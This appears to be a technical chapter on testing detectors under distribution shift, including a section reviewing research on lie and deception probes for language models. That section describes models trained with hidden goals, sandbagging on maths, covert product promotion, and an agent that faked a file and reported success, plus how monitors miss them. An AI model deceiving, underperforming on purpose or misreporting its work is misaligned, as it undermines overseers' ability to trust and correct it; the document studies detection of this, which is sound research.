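A test result can limit the miss rate even on inputs from a new source, as long as the targets there aren't too different from those in the test. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of test targets that are of kind *x*, *q*(*x*) the share in use, and *m*(*x*) the detector's miss rate for that kind. If no kind of target is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test, then *q*(*x*) ≤ *k* × *p*(*x*) for every *x*, and

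miss rate in use = Σ *q*(*x*) *m*(*x*) ≤ *k* × Σ *p*(*x*) *m*(*x*) = *k* × tested miss rate

Suppose the tested miss rate is 10% and the requirement allows 30% in use. The detector meets the requirement as long as *k* is no more than 3.

The limit can't be tighter without further information. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test appear at night, and the detector misses all of those and no others. Its tested miss rate is 10%, but on a route where 30% of pedestrians appear at night, it misses 30%. A detector that missed 10% of pedestrians both by day and by night would still miss 10% on that route.

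For targets of a kind absent from the test, *p*(*x*) is zero, so no value of *k* is large enough and the detector could miss all of them. If such targets make up a share *s* of those in use and the rest stay within the factor *k*, the miss rate in use is at most *s* + *k* × the tested miss rate. With a tested miss rate of 10% and a limit of 30% in use, up to 5% of the targets in use can be of unfamiliar kinds if *k* is 2.5, but none can if *k* is 3.

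The tested miss rate in these formulas should be the highest rate consistent with the test results, not the observed rate. Catching 29 of 29 targets shows a miss rate of at most 10%, so with *k* = 3 it supports a claim of at least 70% detection in use. To support a claim of 90%, the test must show a miss rate of at most 3.3%, which takes 89 targets without a miss. Protecting against a threefold change in the mix therefore requires about three times as many targets.

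Justifying a value for *k* is the hard part. Weather records can show how much more often fog occurs in one city than in another, but two sets of images can differ in many other ways. Testing each condition separately helps because the frequency of each condition then no longer matters, and *k* only has to cover differences within a condition.

The bound is of little use when attackers try to evade the detector. If one style of role-play made up 1 in 1,000 test attacks and an attacker uses nothing else, *k* is 1,000, and a tested miss rate of 10% gives a bound far above 100%. The bound also depends on the detector and the correct labels staying the same after the test.

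### When nobody can be sure of the labels

These calculations assume the tester knows which inputs are targets. Someone who makes a metal specimen with a crack in it knows the crack is there. Deception by a language model is harder to label, because the same false statement may be a lie, a mistake or part of a story.

Even a few label errors can make a test useless. If 5% of the supposed targets are benign, a perfect detector will correctly ignore them and pass the 29-target test only 23% of the time. Conversely, if every example labelled as deceptive contains an obvious cue, such as an instruction to lie, a detector that has learned only the cue will pass.

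In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception. A system is strategically deceptive when it systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Researchers need examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest, and Smith and colleagues describe three obstacles to getting them.

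Some deceptive behaviour is only reflex or habit. A stick insect misleads predators without intending anything, and a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may just have learned that whining works. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which could be a plan to fool the monitor or just a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. The difference matters because a detector that responds to plans may not respond to habits. To tell which it is, researchers have to change what the model has reason to believe and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

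Role-play causes a different ambiguity. Language models rarely deceive spontaneously, so researchers often give them a part to play. In one benchmark prompt, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him the documents were safe, but it wrote the answer as fiction, including a description of its own racing pulse. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. The benchmark labels the answer as dishonest, though the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

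A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming this. They think the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the claim was false but not a lie. Many test sets are built by establishing a model's belief in one conversation and assuming that it holds in another.

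It is easier to attribute beliefs to animals than to language models because researchers have a fair idea of what animals want, and can use it to infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model also only produces text, so there are no separate actions to compare with its words.

### Workarounds and the results so far

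Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and judge each useful but insufficient. Researchers have since published strong detection results with several of them, so readers can compare that judgment with measured performance.

One workaround is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) took roughly this approach, training a probe on prompted pairs of honest and deceptive responses. They reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. With the threshold corrected, detection on the role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected figure still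 measures only the detection of role-played deception, which may or may not resemble strategic deception.

Later in 2025, the Liars' Bench paper tested this type of probe on a wider range of lies. According to Cooney and colleagues, its accuracy was close to chance in many settings. Some of the labels in Liars' Bench are disputed. In one part, models answered questions about dangerous science under pressure not to help, and a wrong answer to a question they could otherwise answer counted as a lie. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama 3.3 70B's answers, it disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model also makes mistakes, and Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the possible mislabelling affects published results. If a third of the examples labelled as lies in a test set are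 not lies, a low detection rate could be due to either the probe or the labels.

More varied training data can help detectors generalise. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes on Google's Gemma 3 models were fragile after standard training, but reached a mean AUC of about 0.98 on unfamiliar writing styles once the training data included more styles. This is good evidence that probes can handle a change of style, but not that they can handle a change in the reason for lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) covers more kinds of deception. It trains probes on simple true and false statements, then tests them on ten separate datasets. For some results, it runs every probe on a dataset and reports the best score. This shows what the right probe could achieve, but a developer facing an unfamiliar kind of deception wouldn't know which probe to pick.

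Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a secret and deny it, then check its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to confirm that it knows the truth. Smith and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may teach the model only to deny the secret, and that labels based on written reasoning leave out any deception the model doesn't write down.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute combined the two methods. They trained 13 such models, including some that believed the user was a particular gender but denied knowing it. To check that these models held the belief and had not just memorised a denial, they set tasks that depended on it indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where some verb forms depend on the speaker's gender. The newer of their two base models acted on the belief in 78% of cases and the older one in 60%.

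They then compared how well detectors caught these trained lies with how well they caught prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign inputs that raise no alarm, so 0.50 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies → trained lies | AUC, prompted lies → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
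| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, with an AUC of 0.75. Its balanced accuracy was close to chance at least partly because the threshold, set on ordinary responses, was wrong for the new ones. A language model that read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. They acknowledge that this problem is partly circular. Researchers can't prove that a model is lying without some way to detect the lie, so their test sets leave out lies that nobody can detect.

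Another workaround is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 163,016 training transcripts, most of which contain evidence of the truth. For example, a model might contradict a tool result it had just received. Such labels are much easier to check, although role-play and changed beliefs can still make them wrong.

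Their probes did well on agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) instructed to complete a hidden side task. In 14 simulated scenarios, their best AUC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read only the agent's actions. Each step is labeled by whether it served the side task, which another model can judge from the record without anyone having to settle what the agent intended. The result is good evidence that probes can catch this kind of sabotage.

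These results don't show that a probe meets a requirement. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate on the same benign steps they used to report detection, so the results don't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would keep to that rate. Fourteen scenarios is also a small sample of the situations an agent might meet. Even if they were a random sample and the probe had worked in every one, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it works in at least 81% of such situations.

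Results varied much more on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at maths. The AUC for that last model rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, so Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it didn't believe it had the goal when they asked without one. They may be right, but if a low score can count as evidence that the label was wrong, the test can't show that the probe failed.

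The eighth model secretly promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. When the model denied this, the probe caught 94% of the denials made to business customers, at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 2% of the same denials made to users on the free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as a different character with free users, and that this character doesn't believe it has the goal of promoting the company. On that view, the denials to free users aren't lies and the probe is working correctly. An auditor who questioned the model as a free user would still miss the goal.

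Smith and colleagues also suggest studying models that take actions, since what a model does can contradict what it says, though they expect natural examples to be hard to label. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and compared each agent's report with what it had done. One agent that couldn't forward a return label created a text file with the same filename, sent it instead, and reported success. A language model labelled the reports by whether they misled the user, regardless of intent.

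They trained probes to detect such reports by Google's Gemini models. The probe for outright false claims had an AUC of 0.979, but only 37 test runs contained such claims.

| False alarm rate per turn | Runs with false claims detected | Honest 16-turn runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) | 15% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) | 28% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 56% |

The last column assumes that turns are independent and uses the average run length of 16 turns. At the loosest threshold, the probe passes the 90/95 test for detection because it caught more than 29 targets without a miss, but it would also raise an alarm in more than half of honest runs. At the strictest threshold, it misses four of every five runs with false claims. The probe used the activations of a second model that was processing Gemini's transcripts, so its score can reflect signs of a false claim in the text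 but not what Gemini believed.

With labels like these, a developer can set a requirement for detecting false reports or hidden side tasks and test it with the sample sizes above. For strategic deception by a capable model, nobody has confidently labelled examples to test on, so there is no measured miss rate to multiply by *k*. Cooney and colleagues conclude that high-confidence claims about what a model believes are well out of reach, but that lie detectors could still be useful as one auditing tool among several. Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless either. They recommend ruling out role-play in each test and studying how a model's beliefs carry over from one conversation to another. They also accept that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones. Developers would still need evidence that it does before taking a step as serious as pausing a model's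 deployment because of an alarm.

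## Methods for keeping a detector within its requirement

If a detector fails its test in one operating condition, its developer can change the training, the scoring or the threshold, or keep updating the detector while people use it. Each method helps with only some shifts, and a change that helps in one condition can push the detector below its requirement in another.

### Training on more varied data

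The most direct remedy is to collect training examples from more sources. *Community Forensics* (2024) tested this on detectors of AI-generated images by keeping the number of training images at 100,000 and varying the number of image generators that produced them from 3 to 3,333. Performance on a wider set of generators rose steadily up to about 1,000 training generators and then began to flatten.

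The variety of generator types mattered as well as the number of generators. All the generators in that experiment were latent diffusion models. A detector trained on 774,000 images from 19 hand-picked generators of several types performed about as well as one trained on 1.9 million images from 4,763 latent diffusion generators. Training on both sets worked better than training on either alone.

Training on varied data may still leave the threshold in the wrong place. When tested on 21 generators absent from training, the best detector ranked generated images above real ones almost perfectly, with a mean average precision of 0.987. However, it classified only 89.2% of images correctly, because its learned threshold transferred less well to the new generators than its ranking did.

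This method assumes that the next source will resemble something in the collection. Adding more examples of a familiar kind can make a detector worse on unfamiliar kinds. In *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026), adding more types of GAN (an older family of image generators) to the training data improved detection of GAN images but sharply reduced detection of images from diffusion models. After a concept shift, new data can help only if someone labels it by the new rule.

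### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a detector can neglect a rare condition at little cost. Worst-group training instead chooses the model parameters θ that minimise

max over groups *g* of (average training loss of θ on group *g*)

The developer needs to know the group of each training example, but not of the examples the detector sees in use. The objective also covers changes in how common each group is, as does a requirement set for each condition.

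For a detector, each group should combine a label with a condition, such as pedestrians in fog or empty roads in fog. Otherwise, good results on empty roads could hide missed pedestrians. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines its groups this way. In one task, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds in the training photographs appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 photographs showed a waterbird on land.

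| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Worst-group training works poorly on its own because a large network can fit every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves little for the objective to improve. On a second task, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either objective before the fit was restricted. Worst-group training with early stopping raised it to 88.3%.

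The increase from 21.3% to 84.6% overstates the benefit, since the strong penalty made ordinary training much worse. If we compare the best result from each objective, the increase is from 60.0% to 86.0%, while average accuracy falls by about four points. That is still a large improvement for a detector that must meet its requirement in every condition.

However, a low training loss on a small group is weak evidence that the detector will perform well on new photographs from that group. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test photographs than on training photographs, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. The method also does not protect against a group that nobody listed, or against a change within a group, such as denser fog.

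### Removing nuisance variation from the score

A developer can also leave the trained detector unchanged and correct its scores for changes unrelated to the target. *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) does this for industrial inspection, including the detection of defects in aero-engine blades. A fixed network turns each patch of a photograph into 768 numbers, and a second network, trained only on defect-free blades, predicts those numbers. The difference between the actual and predicted numbers is called the residual. A large residual suggests a defect, but new lighting also makes the residual larger.

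To find the directions in which such changes move the numbers, Cao and colleagues altered photographs of sound blades. They changed the brightness, contrast, colour and shading in some and the background in others. For each of these two families of changes, they kept the 16 directions with the strongest movement. If the columns of a matrix *V* are these 32 directions, the corrected residual is

*r*′ = *r* − *VV*ᵀ*r*

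The correction needs no pictures of defects or of the new conditions, but it assumes that the artificial changes resemble the real ones. It also removes some evidence of defects. The 32 directions it removes accounted for about 42% of the squared size of the residuals for both defective and sound patches, ten times the share that 32 random directions would account for. The method can still work because it shrinks both kinds of residual by similar proportions, so defects continue to stand out.

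The correction raised the average AUC across unchanged conditions and three kinds of shift from 0.867 to 0.910. The 0.910 came from the best of five training runs, which averaged 0.908. The size of the residuals on sound patches shows which shifts the correction repairs.

| Change in the photographs | Excess residual before correction | Excess residual after correction |
|---|---|---|
| New background | 23% | 10% |
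| New lighting | 20% | 16% |
| New viewpoint | 10% | 10% |

The excess is how much larger the residuals are than in unchanged conditions. The correction does not reduce it for a new viewpoint, which the artificial changes did not imitate, and the AUC was lowest there, at 0.860. Sound blades still have larger residuals than usual after all three changes, so a threshold set before the changes could produce too many false alarms. Cao and colleagues report AUC rather than false alarms at a fixed threshold, so their results don't show whether it would.

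### Keeping the false alarm rate constant

Radar engineers have long dealt with background noise that varies from place to place. A radar receives echoes from rain and waves as well as from ships, so a threshold that suits a calm sea causes many false alarms in a storm. In the basic constant false alarm rate method, the receiver estimates the noise around each position by averaging the power at nearby positions. It skips the adjacent ones because a target's own echo can spill into them. It raises an alarm if the power at the position being tested exceeds a fixed multiple of the average.

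Suppose the noise power follows an exponential distribution. A fixed threshold of 4.6 times the usual average gives 1% false alarms, but if the noise doubles, the rate rises to 10%. A threshold that doubles with the noise keeps the rate at 1%. If the receiver estimates the average from only 20 neighbours, the multiple has to be about 5.2 to allow for errors in the estimate, so the receiver detects fewer signals.

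The method assumes that the neighbouring positions have the same noise as the one being tested. This assumption fails at a coastline, and a second ship among the neighbours can raise the threshold enough to hide the first. The method also can't make weak targets visible. When the noise doubles, an echo has to be roughly twice as strong to raise an alarm.

A learned detector has no neighbouring cells to average, so Diskin and colleagues build the constraint into training. Their network minimises

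classification loss + λ × Σ *d*(benign scores in condition *z*, benign scores in condition *z*′)

where the sum runs over pairs of conditions. The distance *d* is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar two scores from the same condition are with how similar two scores from different conditions are. It is zero only if the two distributions match, in which case every threshold gives the same false alarm rate in both. A larger λ puts more weight on a constant rate and less on accuracy.

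Besides the two simulations described earlier, the study included a test with non-Gaussian noise of unknown strength. The penalised network was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one and kept its false alarm rate nearly constant. The best classical method did slightly better but took 25 milliseconds to process 10,000 inputs, while the network took 0.8 milliseconds.

The penalty covers only benign scores in the training conditions. A detector can therefore keep its false alarm rate at exactly 1% in fog while missing most of the pedestrians there, and that rate may change in a condition the simulator never produced.

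### Resetting the threshold

The repair that takes the least work is to move the threshold and leave the scores unchanged. The developer collects recent benign scores and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of them exceed. The table shows this repair for three of the shifts in the earlier worked example, where the detector originally had a threshold of 2.326 and caught 75% of targets.

| Shift | New threshold | False alarm rate, before → after reset | Detection rate, before → after reset |
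|---|---|---|---|
| A: benign mean rises by 0.5 | 2.826 | 3.4% → 1.0% | 75% → 57% |
| B: both means rise by 0.5 | 2.826 | 3.4% → 1.0% | 88% → 75% |
| C: target mean falls to 2 | 2.326 | 1.0% → 1.0% | 37% → 37% |

The reset fully repairs shift B. In shift A, it restores the false alarm rate but lowers detection to 57%, because benign inputs and targets now overlap more. In shift C, the benign scores have not moved, so the reset changes nothing. The developer could restore 75% detection by lowering the threshold to 1.326, but false alarms would rise to 9%. Only a better scoring function can restore both rates in A or C.

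The number of benign scores also affects how precisely the new threshold can be set. With 1,000 scores, only ten determine the threshold, and the true false alarm rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 10,000, it will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

Developers who can't label recent inputs might treat them all as benign and set the threshold so that 1% of them raise an alarm. This does little harm if 1 in 1,000 inputs is a target, and the original detector still catches 74% of targets. If 5% are targets, the threshold rises to about 3.85 and detection falls to 20%, so a monitor that resets its threshold this way would become less sensitive during a wave of attacks.

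### Correcting for a changed target frequency

When only the target frequency changes, the benign scores give no reason to move the threshold. The meaning of a score changes, though, if the detector outputs the probability that an input is a target. The correction is

new odds = old odds × (target odds in use ÷ target odds in training)

Suppose half the training data was targets and the detector gives an input a 90% probability of being a target, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 1,000 inputs is a target in deployment, correcting for the lower rate gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. A developer who wants to minimise expected loss can then apply the Bayes threshold to the corrected probability, unless this would push the detection rate below a required minimum.

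The new frequency is often unknown, but the developer can estimate it from the share of inputs that raise an alarm:

target share = (alarm share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This works only if neither error rate has changed. In shift A, where 3.46% of inputs raise an alarm, the formula gives a target share of 3.3%, more than 30 times the true share. Lowering the threshold to match that estimate would add to the false alarms. In shift C, the formula implies that targets have become half as common, when the detector is actually missing more of them.

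### Weighted conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that limits the false positive rate, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Given 999 benign calibration scores, the developer uses the 990th smallest as the threshold. If a new benign input comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 1% of the time.

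*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extended this to new inputs that have a different distribution. Let *w*(*x*) be how many times as common a benign input *x* is in use as in calibration. The threshold for a new input *x* is then the smallest *t* for which

Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) over scores *s*ᵢ ≤ *t* ≥ (1 − α) × [Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) over all scores + *w*(*x*)]

where α is the permitted false alarm rate. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the threshold rises if difficult inputs become more common and falls if easy ones do.

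Suppose a misuse monitor gives ordinary prompts scores with a mean of 0 and harmless security questions scores with a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Security questions make up 10% of the 10,000 benign calibration prompts, and a threshold of 2.59 gives 1% false alarms. If they grow to 30% of benign prompts in use, the false alarm rate doubles to 2%. Giving each security question in the calibration set a weight of 3 and each ordinary prompt a weight of 0.78 raises the threshold to 2.90, which restores the 1% rate. The developer needs no new labels if the weights are known. But the guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover detection, which falls from 66% to 54% if targets have a mean score of 3.

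According to *KMM-CP* (2026), the weighted method assumes that the shift is purely a covariate shift and that new inputs lie within the range of the calibration data. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of prompt that is missing from that data. The developer also has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to separate old inputs from recent ones, and errors in the weights weaken the guarantee.

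Uneven weights also make the threshold less reliable. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a rule of thumb for the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*². In the example, the 10,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 6,900. The 1% guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may give a higher rate. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) notes that weighting generally makes this worse, and that a developer who wants a limit that holds for their own calibration set has to aim for a stricter rate than required.

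*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives similar weights for a change in how common each label is. A threshold set only on benign scores doesn't need them, because every calibration example has the same label and therefore the same weight.

### Retraining

Retraining on newly labelled data can correct for shifts that adjusting the threshold cannot, including a change in the correct labels. In malware detection, attackers keep rewriting their programs. *Trident* (2026) reports that the predominant method there is for experts to label new files periodically and for the developer to add them to the training set and retrain. This works but is slow and costly. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old detector keeps making decisions on shifted data until its replacement is ready.

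Because labels arrive late, some developers let the detector label new files itself and retrain it on its most confident answers. But if it confidently labels a new kind of malware as harmless, that file enters the training set with the wrong label, and the next version is even more likely to miss others like it. According to *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), the performance of DroidEvolver, an earlier method of this kind, dropped suddenly and severely when researchers tested it with a realistic share of malware.

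Their own method retrains the detector monthly and sets a separate confidence threshold for each class. They found that malware changes more than harmless software, so detectors are less confident about it, and a single threshold could fill the new training data with harmless files. *LFreeDA* (2025), another method without new labels, improved accuracy by up to 12.6% over an unchanged Windows malware detector and came within about 4% of one retrained with true labels. Self-labelling is less promising against an attacker who can make malware look convincingly harmless, because the detector will then confidently mislabel it.

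Retraining isn't always worthwhile. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes correcting the probabilities after a moderate shift and retraining only when the ranking of inputs has worsened. This fits the worked example, where moving the threshold fixes the detector under shift B but not under A or C.

### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model as it processes new inputs, without labels. The simplest version uses the current batch of inputs to recalculate the averages that a network uses to normalise its internal values. A method called TENT also adjusts some parameters to make the model's predictions more confident.

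Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three such methods on small photographs with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The methods raised accuracy by an average of 12 to 13 percentage points. On the hardest of the 75 conditions, TENT raised it from 27% to 67%. But each method did worse than no adaptation in six or seven conditions, mostly mild ones such as light fog or slightly brighter pictures, where the model was already at least 90% accurate. These losses were small (TENT lost 1.1 points on the mildest change in brightness), but they could matter for a detector that only just meets its requirement in ordinary weather.

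They found no collapse over a stream of 256 batches. Longer streams can end very differently, as Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, showed for methods that use two copies of the model. One copy, the student, learns from the predictions of the other, the teacher. After each step, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

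new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

The table gives the accuracy of one such method on damaged photographs. The last column uses a separate benchmark.

| Model | Standard stream | Same stream repeated 20 times | Separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Teacher that follows the student | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Teacher that never changes | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

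When the teacher is updated to follow the student, the original model makes up less than 1% of the teacher after 5,000 steps. By then the teacher has absorbed the student's mistakes and trains the student less accurately, so the errors reinforce each other. Keeping the teacher fixed prevents this, while updating it more slowly only delays it. In another test, a slower teacher did better than a fixed one over 20 repetitions but much worse by 100. A developer who tested only on the standard stream would have seen a nine-point improvement and no sign of the later collapse.

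Adaptation may be especially risky for detectors of rare targets. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that adaptation can collapse, particularly under severe shifts, so that the model gives every input the same label. It also reports that adaptation becomes unstable with small batches, mixed shifts or changing class frequencies. If 1 input in 1,000 were a target, a detector that called everything benign would still be 99.9% accurate, so high accuracy would not rule out a collapse.

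There is less evidence for object detectors, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey, describes test-time adaptation as barely explored for them. In *FogTTA* (2026), adapting a detector to foggy street scenes raised its mean average precision by only 1.5 points, to 57.6%. *Bayesian Test-time Adaptation for Object Recognition and Detection with Vision-language Models* (2025) reports a larger gain on damaged photographs, from 35.95% to 40.67%. Neither result shows whether a detector with a fixed threshold would meet a limit on misses or false alarms in each condition.

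### Why each update needs a new test

A passed test applies only to the scoring function and threshold tested. Retesting is easiest when only the threshold changes, because the scores stay the same. If the developer has stored scores for enough recent labelled inputs from each operating condition, they can calculate the new detection and false alarm rates without running the detector again. The developer still has to check both rates, because the threshold reset in shift A fixed the false alarm rate but lowered the detection rate by 18 points.

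Retraining changes the scores themselves, so every listed condition needs testing again, including those the update was not meant to affect. With monthly updates, the 29-target test is too small, because a good detector is no more likely to pass it 12 times in a year than to pass it in all 12 conditions of the earlier example. If every version caught slightly less than 90% of targets, there would be a 44% chance that at least one of the 12 would pass by luck. A good detector rarely fails the 103-target test, but that test needs new labelled targets for every condition each month. Reusing targets would save labels, but the developer would gradually tune the detector to them.

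A detector that adapts continuously may change before anyone finishes testing it. The developer can let a copy adapt in the background and put it into service only after it passes the tests. Alternatively, the developer can test the adaptation procedure itself on recorded streams at least as long as the planned period of use, with realistic target frequencies and different orders of conditions. With this second option, the developer also returns to the original model at the end of each period. Both options give up some of the speed that makes adaptation attractive, but without one of them, the developer has no test result for the detector in use.

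## Detecting harmful shift after deployment

A detector that passed its test before release can stop meeting its requirement when its inputs change, so it needs continued checking after deployment. A shift is harmful if it raises the detector's error by more than a stated tolerance. Counting errors requires correct labels, which in everyday use usually arrive late, cost money or never arrive.

### Why a change in the inputs is a poor warning

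Many monitoring tools compare recent inputs with older ones and warn if they differ, but whether a difference is harmful also depends on the detector. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another. Accuracy fell by 13.8 percentage points for ResNet-18 and by 7.4 points for ViT-B/16. If a drop of up to 10 points is acceptable, the same change in the photographs is harmful for ResNet-18 but not for ViT-B/16.

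People can't reliably judge by eye whether a shift is harmful. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) took a network trained on clean handwritten digits and tested it on digits that had been blurred, overlaid with a zigzag, or moved within the frame. Only the moved digits consistently raised the error by more than the tolerance of 10 points, although they look the least damaged to a person.

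Other shifts are very harmful but barely change the inputs. When the mean target score in the earlier worked example falls from 3 to 2, the miss rate rises from 25% to 63%. But the distribution of scores over all inputs changes by less than 0.04%, because 99.9% of the inputs are benign.

Labels don't solve the problem if the test still looks for any change. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried an existing method that uses labels to measure how unusual each new result is compared with earlier ones. It reacted similarly to a slow drift that did little damage and to one that did a lot. It also missed a harmful shift present from the first day, because the later data looked just like the earlier data.

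### Warning when the error passes a limit

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose to warn only when there is good evidence against the statement

running error ≤ tested error + tolerance, at every moment since release

The running error is the average of the detector's expected error over all inputs since release. Their test has four steps:

1. Before release, calculate the error on a labelled sample and an upper confidence bound on the true error.
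2. After release, update the average observed error whenever a new label arrives.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the running error.
4. Warn if the lower bound is above the upper bound from step 1 plus the tolerance.

The developer sets a maximum chance of a false warning and divides it between the two bounds. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false warning is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including gradual drift.

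The upper bound makes the test less sensitive than the tolerance suggests. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled examples gave an upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error, and the tolerance was 5 points. The error observed after release therefore had to be clearly more than 7.5 points above the error measured before it. A larger test set before release would have lowered this 7.5-point threshold, but more data after release could not have.

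A developer with a fixed requirement can skip step 1 and compare the lower bound with the required limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of warning once accuracy drops below 80%.

Overall error is the wrong quantity to track for a detector of rare targets. When the miss rate in the worked example rises from 25% to 63%, the overall error rises only from 1.02% to 1.06%, so a test that tolerates even a one-point rise would never give a warning. Overall error can also rise when the error rate for each class stays the same. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the classifier gets about 33% of one class wrong and 6% of the other. If the harder class grows from 25% to 75% of the inputs, the overall error doubles from 13% to 26%. It is safer to run separate tests on labelled targets and labelled benign inputs. Both samples must include inputs that raised no alarm.

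### Why ordinary tests can't be repeated

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false warning rate keeps to that rate if it is run once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. If it is run every day on that day's labels, the chance of at least one false warning within 30 days is 79%. Testing all the labels collected so far each day makes this chance grow more slowly, because successive tests share data, but a false warning is still certain eventually. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the error rate of an ordinary bound soon exceeded its nominal 10% when they rechecked the bound as data arrived.

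One fix is to divide the 5% among all the tests. Under one of the divisions tried, the thirtieth test gets only about 0.003%, so only very strong evidence would produce a warning. A confidence sequence is less conservative. It is a series of bounds, one for each moment, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is ever wrong.

Betting is one way to build such a sequence. Suppose the tested miss rate is 25%, and a gambler with a stake of 1 suspects that it has risen to 63%. The stake is multiplied by 2.52 (0.63 ÷ 0.25) each time the detector misses a labelled target and by 0.493 (0.37 ÷ 0.75) each time it catches one. If the true miss rate is still 25%, the average multiplier is

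0.25 × 2.52 + 0.75 × 0.493 = 1

so the game is fair, and with a lower miss rate the gambler loses on average. In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. A developer who warns when the stake reaches 20 can therefore check it after every label and still have at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false warning. Four misses in a row are enough, since 2.52⁴ is about 40.

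To turn the bets into a confidence sequence, the developer places a separate bet against every possible miss rate. The lower bound is the smallest rate whose bet has not yet reached 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas found in simulations that bounds based on betting gave the earliest warnings when the new distribution stayed constant. They used a different bound for drifting data because the betting version assumes a constant error rate.

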